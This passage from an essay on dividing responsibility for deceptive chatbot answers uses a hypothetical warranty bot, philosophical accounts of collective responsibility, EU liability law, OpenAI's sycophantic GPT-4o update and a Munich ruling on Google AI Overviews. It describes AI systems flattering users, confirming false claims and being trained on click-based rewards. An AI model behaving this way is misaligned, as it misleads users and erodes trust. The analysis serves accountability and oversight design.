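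A shop that knows about the tendency and profits from it comes closest to the conspirators. Suppose the manager reads the chat logs, notices that the bot confirms whatever warranty the customer suggests, sees that sales have risen, and leaves the bot alone. The extra sales come from customers who believe the wrong figure, so the false belief is the means to the sale, even if the manager calls it a side effect of selling heaters. An employee who understands this and writes the bot a warmer greeting has joined in, and so have the developer's sales staff if they recommend the bot to shops because the false beliefs raise sales.

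Text authors take part in nothing of this kind. The seller who exaggerated in 2005 and the man who joked about a hundred-year warranty had no common project with each other, let alone with a chatbot's developer. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the book, Kutz discusses pollution caused by many people acting separately. He concedes that individual polluters do not intentionally participate in a collective act, so the usual basis for complicity is missing. The customer who asks about a warranty does not take part in a project to mislead anyone either.

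People have an obvious motive to describe their actions in a way that leaves out the wrong. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory does military research. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her activities make sense only if she also intends the goal of the Defense Department, which funds them, and that she can't psychologically sustain her disclaimer. Pauer-Studer thinks this answer depends too much on psychology, because some people can easily deceive themselves.

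She would instead compare the person's description of their job with the rules and standards of success that define the practice they work in. If the two are incompatible, the description fails, however sincerely the person believes it. Suppose an engineer says the team's job is to make the chatbot accurate, but the developer releases whichever version gets the most approval clicks and never measures accuracy. The engineer can't coherently describe the work as a search for accuracy, because by the team's own standard a more accurate model that users liked less would be a failure. An investigator could check this by reading the release criteria, without finding out what the engineer privately intended.

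### Knowledge in place of a shared goal

Lawson thinks that Kutz excuses too many people. Motorists' combined emissions do great harm, and motorists can know that they are contributing without sharing a goal. Lawson therefore replaces intentional participation with knowing contribution. On this principle, people who knowingly contribute to a harm are accountable for all the harm that everyone's contributions cause together, whatever difference their own part makes.

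Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns almost no blame to each of the ten thousand raters who knowingly reward false answers. Lawson's principle avoids this result, because each rater who understands what the ratings are for is responsible for the model's resulting tendency to give false answers.

The principle is also too narrow, because Lawson restricts it to people who know that they are contributing to harm. He sees merit in including those who ought to know, but leaves them out because it is hard to say how much people must find out about the effects of their actions. A training team that never tested its model's product claims, and so never learned that the model flattered customers, would escape responsibility. Holding that team responsible requires Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

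The principle may be too broad in another respect. Anyone who posts a joke today knows that developers train models on public text and that models sometimes repeat nonsense. If that knowledge is enough to make someone accountable, millions of people are accountable for every chatbot's mistakes. Lawson can reply that accountability comes in degrees. He argues that the vice-president of the land-mine company has to treat the sale of mines as if it were worthwhile in itself, because she succeeds only if the mines sell. The engineer has to do so to a lesser extent, and the shipping clerk even less. A product manager whose bonus depends on approval clicks would be like the vice-president. The man who posts a joke doesn't depend on the model's mistakes for anything, so his accountability should be close to zero. However, Lawson offers no way to measure these degrees, and in a company they will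 largely depend on people's jobs.

### Floridi's responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, does not require intention or knowledge for responsibility. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), he considers harm that arises when many people, and perhaps some programs, interact in ways that are individually harmless. He proposes holding every agent in the network that caused the harm fully responsible for it by default.

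The proposal borrows from neural network training, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the layers that produced it. Someone identifies the harmful outcome, then the network of agents that caused it, and assigns full responsibility to each agent. The agents change what they do, and the cycle repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Agents can escape this default responsibility by showing, for instance, that they were not involved. Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, and to know that the others know it, so that people restrain each other before any harm occurs.

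Two Dutch rulings illustrate how the default works and when to override it. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side. When a third joined a pair, the Supreme Court held in 1948 that all three were entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. In 1931 the same court had considered a case in which a fourth boat tied up next to three others on a river where only three could moor side by side. It held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

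The brochure case, in which the bot found a promise about spare parts and everyone had done their job, fits Floridi's proposal well. Under it, the training team, the supplier of the search tool and the shop would all be responsible by default. They resemble the cyclists because each could have asked the others what they had tested. The people who wrote the training text are more like the crews of the first three boats, since they can't remove what a finished model has learned from them. Many also wrote before anyone could have told them about the rule.

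Floridi says that the purpose of this rule is to prevent harm and promote good, not to blame or punish. He admits that responsibility under the rule can be unfair, since it may fall on someone who could have done nothing to avoid the harm. But he doesn't consistently separate responsibility from blame, because he also describes causally responsible agents as "blameable". If a supplier who worked carefully on the search tool is called "fully responsible" for a false warranty, they will take it as an accusation. It is clearer to say that the supplier is answerable for the outcome and has to help correct it, and to reserve blame for people who are at fault and have no excuse.

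Floridi anticipates that his rule may make people too cautious. If everyone in a network is fully responsible for whatever the network produces, some will leave, and reckless members may rely on the care that others take. He suggests incentives to take reasonable risks, much as businesses insure themselves against liability. A small supplier might still refuse to sell search tools for chatbots if one bad answer could make it responsible for everything the other firms did.

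### Claiming the whole loss from one firm

Courts have long used a similarly structured rule for compensation. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who can then seek contributions from the others. The victim can't recover more than the loss.

Suppose 40 of the shop's customers each pay $300 for repairs they thought the warranty covered, a total of $12,000. A court finds three firms liable and sets their shares at 50% for the developer, 30% for the shop and 20% for the search tool's supplier, which has gone bankrupt. If each firm owed only its own share, the customers would get $9,600. Under joint and several liability, they can claim all $12,000 from the shop.

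| | Each firm owes only its share | Joint and several, shop bears the shortfall | Joint and several, solvent firms split the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers receive | $9,600 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Developer pays | $6,000 | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| Shop pays | $3,600 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Supplier pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Legal systems differ on who bears the bankrupt firm's $2,400. In the last column, the developer and the shop split it in proportion to their shares, five to three. Under either joint rule, the customers don't have to work out how much each firm contributed or try to collect from a firm that can't pay. The firms, which know more about the chain, have to settle the shares among themselves or ask a court to do so.

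The main objection to joint liability is that a firm with a small share of the blame may end up paying for everyone. A shop that had to accept the developer's standard contract might also have signed away its right to a contribution from the developer. The rule shifts the risk of insolvency and bad contracts from the victim to the firms, which is fair if they chose their business partners and the victim didn't. It does not make anyone liable who wasn't already, so a court must still decide which firms are liable, and a careful rater owes nothing.

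### What the Product Liability Directive leaves out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies joint and several liability to software, including AI systems. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that firms place on the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the victim can't prove fault. If the manufacturer built a defective component into the product, the component's maker can also be liable, and the victim may then claim the whole amount from either firm. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, or by excluding liability in its terms. Courts can order firms to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect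 is likely.

However, the Directive compensates only certain kinds of loss. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, and a breach of privacy or discrimination does not by itself justify a claim.

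| What the bot wrongly confirms | What the customer loses | Kind of loss covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The heater has a ten-year warranty | $300 for a repair in the third year | No |
| The heater is safe in a bathroom | Medical costs after an electric shock | Yes |
| The heater can stand next to curtains | Furniture at home in a fire | Yes |
| The heater can stand next to curtains | Equipment used only for business | No |
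| Resetting the heater's app deletes nothing | Family photographs | Yes |

Deception often costs people only money, as when they buy the wrong product, miss a refund deadline or follow bad advice about a loan. The Directive leaves those losses to other laws. Even the customer who got an electric shock would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, not just that one of its statements was false. The Directive counts software as a product but does not count information as one, so a developer could argue that a false statement is merely information. The customer could reply that the defect is the software's tendency to agree with people about safety. It is also unclear whether a shop that only uses a supplier's bot on its website would count as a manufacturer.

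For the warranty itself, the customer has to rely on national contract and consumer law, or sue for negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. Mozilla objects that the withdrawal leaves people and businesses with different liability rules across 27 member states. It commissioned a report from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila, who proposes that everyone in the chain should share liability if the claimant can show fault. She would also make fault easier to prove and give claimants better access to evidence, with stricter liability in some cases. Her approach could cover the customer's $300 if the law also allowed claims for purely financial loss.

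### Equal blame and unequal blame

Thompson objected that blaming only the organisation leaves its members either all equally blameworthy or all excused. In the warranty case, the engineer who asked for tests would be judged the same as the manager who refused them. Thompson considers this unfair and thinks it weakens people's reasons to behave well. Sanctions are more likely to work when they target things people could reasonably believe they are responsible for. An engineer who expects the same treatment either way has little reason to risk an argument with the manager.

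Thompson cites the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals, saying that it wanted to give a full account and identify lessons. Thompson replies that those aims are reasons to look at individual responsibility. One of the commission's chairs later gave the more political explanation that a list of bad actors would have torn the commission apart.

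Other critics object to spreading blame at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* quotes the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous", and Stephen Sverdlik, who thought it unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend. Sverdlik's principle would excuse too much, since the training team was negligent even though it did not intend to mislead anyone. But a group can't avoid the problem simply by accepting blame together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the United States Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for a whole crew because of what several sailors did, and that this usually damages morale without achieving its purpose. Sailors at least know one another and can watch what their shipmates do, unlike a rater and a web manager in different countries.

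Kutz's account avoids part of Thompson's objection because it holds individuals accountable and leaves out those who took no part. But Lawson reports a criticism that it treats participants too equally. Every crewman over Dresden had the same kind of intention and answers for the same raid, so it is hard to explain why a commander should answer for more. Kutz's distinction between people who set a group's goals and those who carry out subsidiary tasks would separate the manager from the engineer, but not two engineers with the same task, one of whom objected to the release. To distinguish between them, an investigator needs Thompson's questions about what each knew and could have done.

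Joint responsibility is easier to defend for compensation than for blame. The 40 customers should not have to wait for their $12,000 until someone has judged how much each engineer is to blame. A court can let them claim it from one firm and divide the cost between the firms by their shares. Blame can still depend on what each person knew and what options they had. Thompson does not object to this, since he thinks that organisations can owe compensation whether or not they count as moral agents.

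Keeping the rules separate risks people applying only the one about money. If the developer's insurer pays $6,000 and the developer adds a little to the price of each request, the customers have been treated fairly. But the manager who refused the tests may refuse them again for the next release, and the engineer will have learned that it makes no difference who objected.

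## Duties to prevent the next deception

Someone has to make sure that the developer's next release doesn't repeat the deception. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys writing on accountability and lists four remedies for a failed service: correcting the error, paying compensation, punishing those responsible and guaranteeing non-repetition. An organisation guarantees non-repetition by changing its rules, training and monitoring. Three proposals address who should have such duties.

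### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her account of responsibility with clothing factories in mind. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer. The importer dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Workers at the end of such chains often earn less than the legal minimum wage. The factory owners say competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and the retailers often have no legal responsibility for the factories.

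Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It singles out the people who caused a harm and treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. She thinks this model is right for a factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers. But it leaves out shoppers and retailers, who contribute to bad conditions just by following accepted rules. Young thinks it is usually wrong to blame them, but also wrong to let them say the conditions have nothing to do with them. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular worker's hardship to a particular purchase.

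How much each person should do depends on four considerations, according to a review of Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. People should do more if they have more power over the process, if they are privileged enough to change their habits easily, or if they can organise others (their "collective ability"). The fourth consideration is interest, so victims share the responsibility too. People have some discretion over how much to do, but others can criticise them for doing too little.

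In the warranty case, the developer has the most power, and the shop could easily spare a few hours for checking. The raters have little power on their own, but they have an interest in doing honest work and could jointly ask the contractor for a way to report that they can't tell which answer is true. Customers could ask a consumer group to test shops' chatbots. A seller whose exaggerated page from 2005 is still online could correct it.

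Young reserves the model for structural injustice, in which institutions together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation. A wrong warranty period is too small a harm to qualify, although the treatment of raters on piece rates comes closer. Her reasoning still helps with smaller harms that people keep producing by doing what is normal in their trade. Shops normally reassure hesitant buyers, contractors normally pay per comparison and developers normally work to a launch date, so an investigator who looked only for departures from normal practice would miss all three.

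### Complete, fair and effective duties

Young's four considerations don't determine who should run which test. Van de Poel and his co-authors want to close gaps in responsibility by distributing duties in a way that is complete, fair and effective. In the warranty case, the distribution is complete if every task that matters is assigned to someone, fair if each person's duties are reasonable to expect of them, and effective if carrying out the duties prevents false answers.

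These requirements can conflict. If the shop made customers open the product page and tick a box before relying on any answer, someone would have the task of catching every false answer, and many customers would catch them. But it would be unfair to make customers check the shop's statements about its own goods. Dividing the tests equally among the firms might look fair but prevent very little, because the supplier of the search tool has never seen the shop's brochures.

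The people who caused a problem are not always the right people to fix it. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* makes this point about pollution from medicines. Holding polluters responsible can place the burden on people who can't address the harm, could do so only at excessive cost, or have a good excuse for not knowing about it. One should therefore also ask who is best placed to solve the problem. *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, on antibiotic resistance, gives three conditions for forward-looking responsibility: people's actions must be likely to affect the outcome, they must be aware of this, and they must be able to act differently.

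For a chatbot, each duty should go to someone who can both detect a fault and change what causes it. If nobody can do both, the person who detects the fault needs a way to tell someone who can change the cause.

### Independent and knowledgeable overseers

Somebody also has to notice when the distribution of duties stops working. Thompson proposes "prospective design responsibility" for this. After a failure, investigators first distinguish individual mistakes from defects in the organisation. Then someone with authority names particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this task and the organisation fails again, they can be blamed even if many people contributed to the failure.

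The first step matters because the two kinds of fault need different fixes. If the manager refused the tests out of carelessness, appointing a more careful manager may be enough. If the developer put one person in charge of both the launch date and the safety checks, the next manager will face the same pressure, so the developer needs to separate the two jobs.

Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they do not act under pressure or in ignorance. The two qualities are hard to combine. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years inside it and making friends who tell them things. These ties make it harder to judge the organisation impartially.

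Thompson's example of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows how hard it is to find regulators who are both expert and independent. The federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, the Minerals Management Service, also had the job of promoting it. Some of its top officials enjoyed perks from the industry and took jobs there when they left. Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without the corruption. After the spill, the government split the agency into three parts, which separated the conflicting tasks. But the people who knew enough to regulate drilling still came from the same backgrounds as those they regulated, and were likely to share the industry's views. Thompson therefore favours adding a citizens' advisory council, whose members would be more willing to challenge experts and would give more weight to the effects on the public.

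A single overseer is unlikely to be both knowledgeable and independent enough. The people who know most about a chatbot model's tendency to flatter are usually those who trained it. An outside tester is more independent, but needs the developer's permission to examine the model and may hope for another contract. The developer could appoint an engineer who has no stake in the launch date and can delay a release, along with a panel of shop owners and customers who choose some of the test questions. The panel couldn't explain why the model agrees when a customer states the wrong warranty period, but it would know that customers ask about warranties.

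### Assigning the tasks in the warranty case

Thompson's proposal works only if an overseer can tell when someone has neglected a duty. The table assigns each task to a person who can detect or correct part of the problem, and lists a sign that the person hasn't done it.

| Task | Who has it | Sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of each training document | Head of data curation | Nobody can find which documents came from a site known to publish false claims |
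| Let raters flag answers they can't verify | Author of the rating guidelines | Raters lose pay for flagging, or nobody reads the flags |
| Test for deception before release and after each update | Manager who approves releases | There are no results for the version in use |
| Give the bot the warranty terms and test the finished bot | Shop's web manager | The bot gives warranty periods without consulting the terms |
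| Report errors | Users who notice them | None that would justify a penalty |

A record of sources can prevent another deception only if someone acts on it. Curators can use it to remove an unreliable site before the next model is trained, but that won't change a finished model. If the bot retrieves web pages while answering, the shop or its supplier can block the site the same day.

Pay affects how raters use flags. If a flag earns nothing, few raters will use it. If it earns as much as a judgment, some will flag everything to save time. The contractor could pay the same for both and catch these raters by including some comparisons that show the product page, which an honest rater has no reason to flag. If raters flag 40% of the warranty comparisons without the page, whoever writes the guidelines will know that raters need it.

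Tests for deception should measure the direction of the mistakes as well as their number. The training team could ask about each product's warranty period three times: once without suggesting an answer, once suggesting a period that is too long, and once suggesting one that is too short. A model that agrees with both wrong figures is deferring to the customer, while one that agrees only with the longer figure is making mistakes that favour the seller, which may need a different correction. The manager should decide what error rate is acceptable before seeing the results, because pressure to meet a launch date can make almost any rate look acceptable afterwards.

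Once the shop learns of a mistake, it should also warn other customers who may have been misled. It has records of their conversations, so it can find those who read "ten years" and write to them before their heaters break down.

### Failures between the steps

A bot can still mislead people even when everyone has done these tasks, as the brochure case showed. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the process in which an AI system's components affect one another and their effects build up.

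In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. Another firm's software classifies the case as a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. The remark about momentary stress leads to a formal report and a high-priority case, even though every component may have worked as its supplier intended.

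Existing audits often miss such failures or can't explain them. Auditors who test a model by itself leave out the retrieved messages and the other firm's software, while those who test the finished product may find the bad result without learning which combination produced it. Neumann and Singh want auditors to track data through the points where components meet and to test different configurations, but they don't say who must arrange these audits.

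Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, want everyone in the chain to monitor outcomes after release, because testing beforehand can't predict many harms. They think the developers of the most advanced models can often react fastest, but that other firms must not leave all the work to them. They describe accountability as "composable", meaning that each firm answers for its own contribution and gives the next firm assurances through documents, certificates and contracts.

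Neumann and Singh's argument gives reason to doubt that certificates alone can prevent deception. If a failure comes from a combination of parts, the finished bot can mislead people even when every certificate is accurate. Monitoring outcomes is more promising because it checks what customers read.

Someone must still be responsible for the failures that monitoring finds. The shop should be responsible for failures in its finished bot, because it can test all the parts together. The developer should be responsible for patterns of failure across many shops, because a single shop may never see them.

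Suppose that each month 20 customers suggest a wrong warranty period to a shop's bot, that the bot agrees with 2% of them, and that one in ten of the misled customers complains. The shop would get about one complaint every two years and could reasonably treat it as a one-off error. If 2,000 such shops use the same model, their bots mislead 800 customers a month, and 80 of them complain. Someone reading all 80 complaints would soon notice the pattern.

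Shops therefore need to pass on even isolated complaints, and the developer needs to name someone to read them together. If the model and a supplier's search tool combine to cause the problem, that person should get the firms to agree on a correction and check that it works. The independent overseers should see the complaints too, because the developer might be tempted to blame the shops' instructions every time.

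### What users owe

Percy and d'Avila Garcez also want to hold users accountable, because users help shape a chatbot's answers and some deliberately get around its safeguards. They say this should not shift blame away from developers.

Suppose a man spends 30 messages coaxing the shop's bot into promising a hundred-year warranty, then demands that the shop honour it. The false promise did not mislead him, because he set out to produce it, and he is to blame for trying to exploit it. The customer who asked "it has ten years, right?" neither sought a false answer nor tried to exploit one. A rule that held both responsible because their words affected the answer would ignore this difference.

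Ordinary users can still help, since they are often the first to discover a fault. It is reasonable to expect users to report the wrong answers they notice, if reporting takes a few seconds and somebody reads the reports, but they are not at fault for errors they don't notice.

Making an employee approve the bot's answers and catch every mistake instead would be neither fair nor effective, though it would make the shop's list of duties look complete. Percy and d'Avila Garcez warn against making people responsible without giving them real power to intervene. Their example is a therapist who has to take over from any of several chatbots when the software raises an alarm. They compare finding errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. An employee who had to approve hundreds of answers a day would be in a similar position.

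### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to Young's book that forward-looking duties may let people off for what they have already done. If people fail to carry out a forward-looking responsibility, she argues, Young's view does not treat them as guilty of that failure and only gives them a new responsibility for the future.

Suppose the manager at the developer is assigned a duty in January to test product claims, then releases a model in June without testing it. If responsibility only looks forward, the manager's sole responsibility in July is to test the next model. The manager could skip those tests in December and again be responsible only for testing the model after that. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a related objection, that Young's model plays down the American people's culpability for voting to continue the Iraq war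 by re-electing George W. Bush.

Young's partial reply is that she keeps the liability model, which she calls indispensable, so people can still blame the manager for the June release. But that doesn't cover people who neglect the wider responsibility her own model gives them. A retailer that had known about conditions in its suppliers' factories for twenty years and done nothing, for example, would deserve more than a reminder to do better.

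Thompson's proposal avoids the problem because overseers who neglect their task can be blamed. Toft (2019), in *Climate Change as a Business and Human Rights Issue*, also argues that businesses have both backward-looking and forward-looking duties. People can be blamed for neglecting a duty to prevent future harm, so Nussbaum's objection applies only to forward-looking duties that people can neglect without blame.

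People who fear blame may hide what happened. Thompson points out that an organisation can use an investigation to redesign its roles without punishing anyone. The investigators have to find out who made which decision and what alternatives each person had, but they need not publish names. He admits that it may be practically impossible to criticise how someone did a job without revealing who held it.

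### A duty that everyone holds

Giving everyone a duty may recreate the problem of many hands. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a Swedish study of how clinical research reaches medical practice, notes that a collective responsibility may become no one's. Thompson says something similar about blame: "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". If raters, developers, shops and customers all share a duty to improve chatbots, each may wait for the others. Young also gives people discretion over how much they do, so it would be hard to show that any of them had failed.

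Young would answer that each person individually bears a shared responsibility, whereas a corporation can be responsible without its members being responsible. This gives each person a reason to act, but it does not determine who should do a specific task, such as testing the bot.

It helps to narrow the shared duty so that anyone who notices that an important task has no owner should try to get it assigned, and people with more power should do more. If an engineer at the search tool's supplier realises that nobody has tested the tool with leading questions, the engineer can carry out this duty by writing to the shop and the developer. The firms must then assign the test to a named person, who can be at fault for not running it. They can use Van de Poel's requirement of completeness to check whether any tasks are still unassigned.

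### More overseers and more hands

Thompson admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by creating more hands. He replies that the new people would have oversight as their only task and no conflicting interests. If two bodies of equal rank oversee the same organisation, they can hold joint meetings and follow rules about whose decision takes priority. The problem is harder when one body oversees another, because somebody may have to oversee the higher body, and so on without end.

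He uses the credit rating agencies to show how to avoid this regress. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks paid agencies to rate the risk of the securities they wanted to sell. An agency that gave poor ratings risked losing the bank as a client. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board to choose the agency for each new issue of certain securities, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The banks would still have paid, but they could not have shopped around for a better rating. The board would have chosen agencies by their competence and performance, and would not have rerated the securities itself.

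A similar board could assign outside testers to chatbot developers, who would pay for the tests but couldn't choose the testers. The board's staff would need to recognise a good test but wouldn't have to repeat every one.

This answers the worry about a regress better than the worry about numbers. In the oil spill, several agencies were responsible for oversight but none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster. The same could happen if a developer's safety board, an outside tester and a panel of customers each assumed that another had asked about warranties. Writing down who checks what and giving one person the power to stop a release would help more than adding a fourth body.

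### Volunteering to answer

Even good overseers will miss some failures. Van de Poel and Sand point out that people may be unable to foresee some risks, and that it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for what they can't control.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener argues that in such cases people can voluntarily make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI system by declaring that they are, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. They can do this before or after the harm occurs. Kiener rejects a stronger proposal, in which a military commander accepts blame and punishment in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons under their command may cause.

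If the shop's new manager tells the customer, "I will answer for this," the customer can then ask the manager what happened and complain if the explanation is incomplete. The manager now owes an explanation, and would break that commitment by using the declaration to avoid further questions. This makes the declaration different from the ritual of "taking responsibility" that Thompson criticises, though the two may sound alike.

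Volunteering can't replace assigned duties, because the people with the most to explain may be the least willing to volunteer, and an employer could pressure a junior employee into it. Volunteering is more useful for harm that remains after everyone has answered for their own faults. In the earlier example, a combination that nobody could reasonably have tested misled 340 customers. If someone at the developer or the shop volunteers to answer for it, those customers can get an explanation even though nobody is to blame.

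## Two documented cases judged by each proposal

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people, then volunteered an explanation without naming anyone who would answer for the failure. A year later, a court in Munich held Google liable for false accusations in its AI-written search summaries. Unlike the heater answer, both cases happened, so they also test how well each proposal works with the evidence that outsiders have.

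### How OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

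The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI tunes its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

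Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The release process included no test for sycophancy that could have shown whether the testers were right, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI went by the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

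The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured clicks, preferences and how people used the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win clicks. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy would probably do well on such a test. The other tests did not measure flattery either, so the testers' vague impressions were OpenAI's best evidence about it.

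In a shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and left out the testers' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good report on a technical outage. Someone assigning responsibility from the short account alone would look for a mistake in training, while the longer one also describes a decision by people who had heard a warning.

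Even the longer account leaves large gaps.

| Contributor | What OpenAI reports | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Text authors and data curators | People or existing models wrote the example answers, and the update used fresher data | Whether any of this text encouraged flattery |
| Raters | Nothing specific | Whether paid raters' judgments were part of the main reward signal |
| Training team | It chose the signals and their weights, tested the model and released it | Who made the decision, and how many testers had doubts |
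| Operator | OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself and changed the system prompt on the Sunday | What the prompt said before and after |
| Users | Their clicks became a reward signal, and those in the A/B test seemed to like the model | How much weight the clicks had |

OpenAI writes "we" throughout, names no individual and quotes none of the model's answers. It admits that the answers tended to be "overly supportive but disingenuous", which is a tendency to mislead, but it doesn't identify anyone who came to believe something false. There were probably many such people, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

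OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some users try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It made these promises within days of withdrawing the update, so they are good evidence of what it thought had gone wrong, but they don't show whether it later kept them.

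### What Google's AI wrote about two publishers

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out. It also linked the publisher and its subsidiary to two other companies. Six days later, the same search produced a different text with similar accusations.

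The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the search was producing other texts, with warnings not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The court refused to ban a statement that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because the publishers had not shown that it was false.

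Google's main defence was that an overview only reflects what others have published on the web. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to harm caused by a linked page, and it has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. The judges refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews. Google's AI had answered the query with a "yes", organised the accusations under its own headings and added advice for customers. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other two companies. The first page cited was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publishers.

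Google also pointed to reviews from customers who had paid for subscriptions and received nothing, or who had received poor service. The court replied that reviews by unknown people do not prove anything, and that these did not describe subscription traps. German law required Google to show that the more damaging factual claims were true, and it had not done so. The court therefore treated the complaints about service as untrue without establishing how well the publishers served their customers.

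Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that people know they can't blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The judges accepted that readers could do this, but held that it doesn't relieve anyone of liability for a false statement. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, since many people read only the headline. The overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

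The other main reason was Google's control over the AI. Google had introduced it, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors, but did not, even after the publishers complained. The judges also worried that the publishers might have nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the accusations, and under the rule for search engines Google could have ignored any falsehood that was not obvious. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this concern as one of the three main grounds for the ruling.

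The ruling is less of a precedent for deceptive outputs than it may seem. It protects companies from false statements about them, and the court did not have to find that any reader had believed the overview. The court also did not find that anyone at Google had meant to mislead people or had been careless, because the legal rule it applied does not require fault. The repeated "yes" to a search for "scam" resembles the heater bot's agreement with its customer. But nobody compared that answer with the answer to a neutral search, and Google's AI may instead have confused two companies with similar names.

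The ruling is also interim, so the publishers only had to make their case credible, for example with a sworn statement. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, it was not yet final and Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (July 2026) points to similar decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court may consider the question. Vetrugno sees the German courts converging, although they applied different laws and the Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle.

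### Causal shares and missing experiments

Calculating causal shares for the GPT-4o update would require more experiments than OpenAI's usual process provides. The company tests its adjustments separately and then combines them. If the update had consisted only of the changes to feedback, memory and data, a Shapley calculation would need eight models: one with no changes, three with one change each, three with two changes, and one with all three. OpenAI's process would provide only five of these, because it doesn't test changes in pairs.

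The shares depend heavily on the missing pairs. Suppose that no change increases sycophancy by itself, but all three together increase it by 30 points on some test. If no pair has any effect, each change has a share of 10 points. If feedback and memory together already produce the full 30 points, and the other pairs do nothing, then feedback and memory have 15 each and the data has none. The five available models would give identical results in both cases. OpenAI would also have had to measure sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it.

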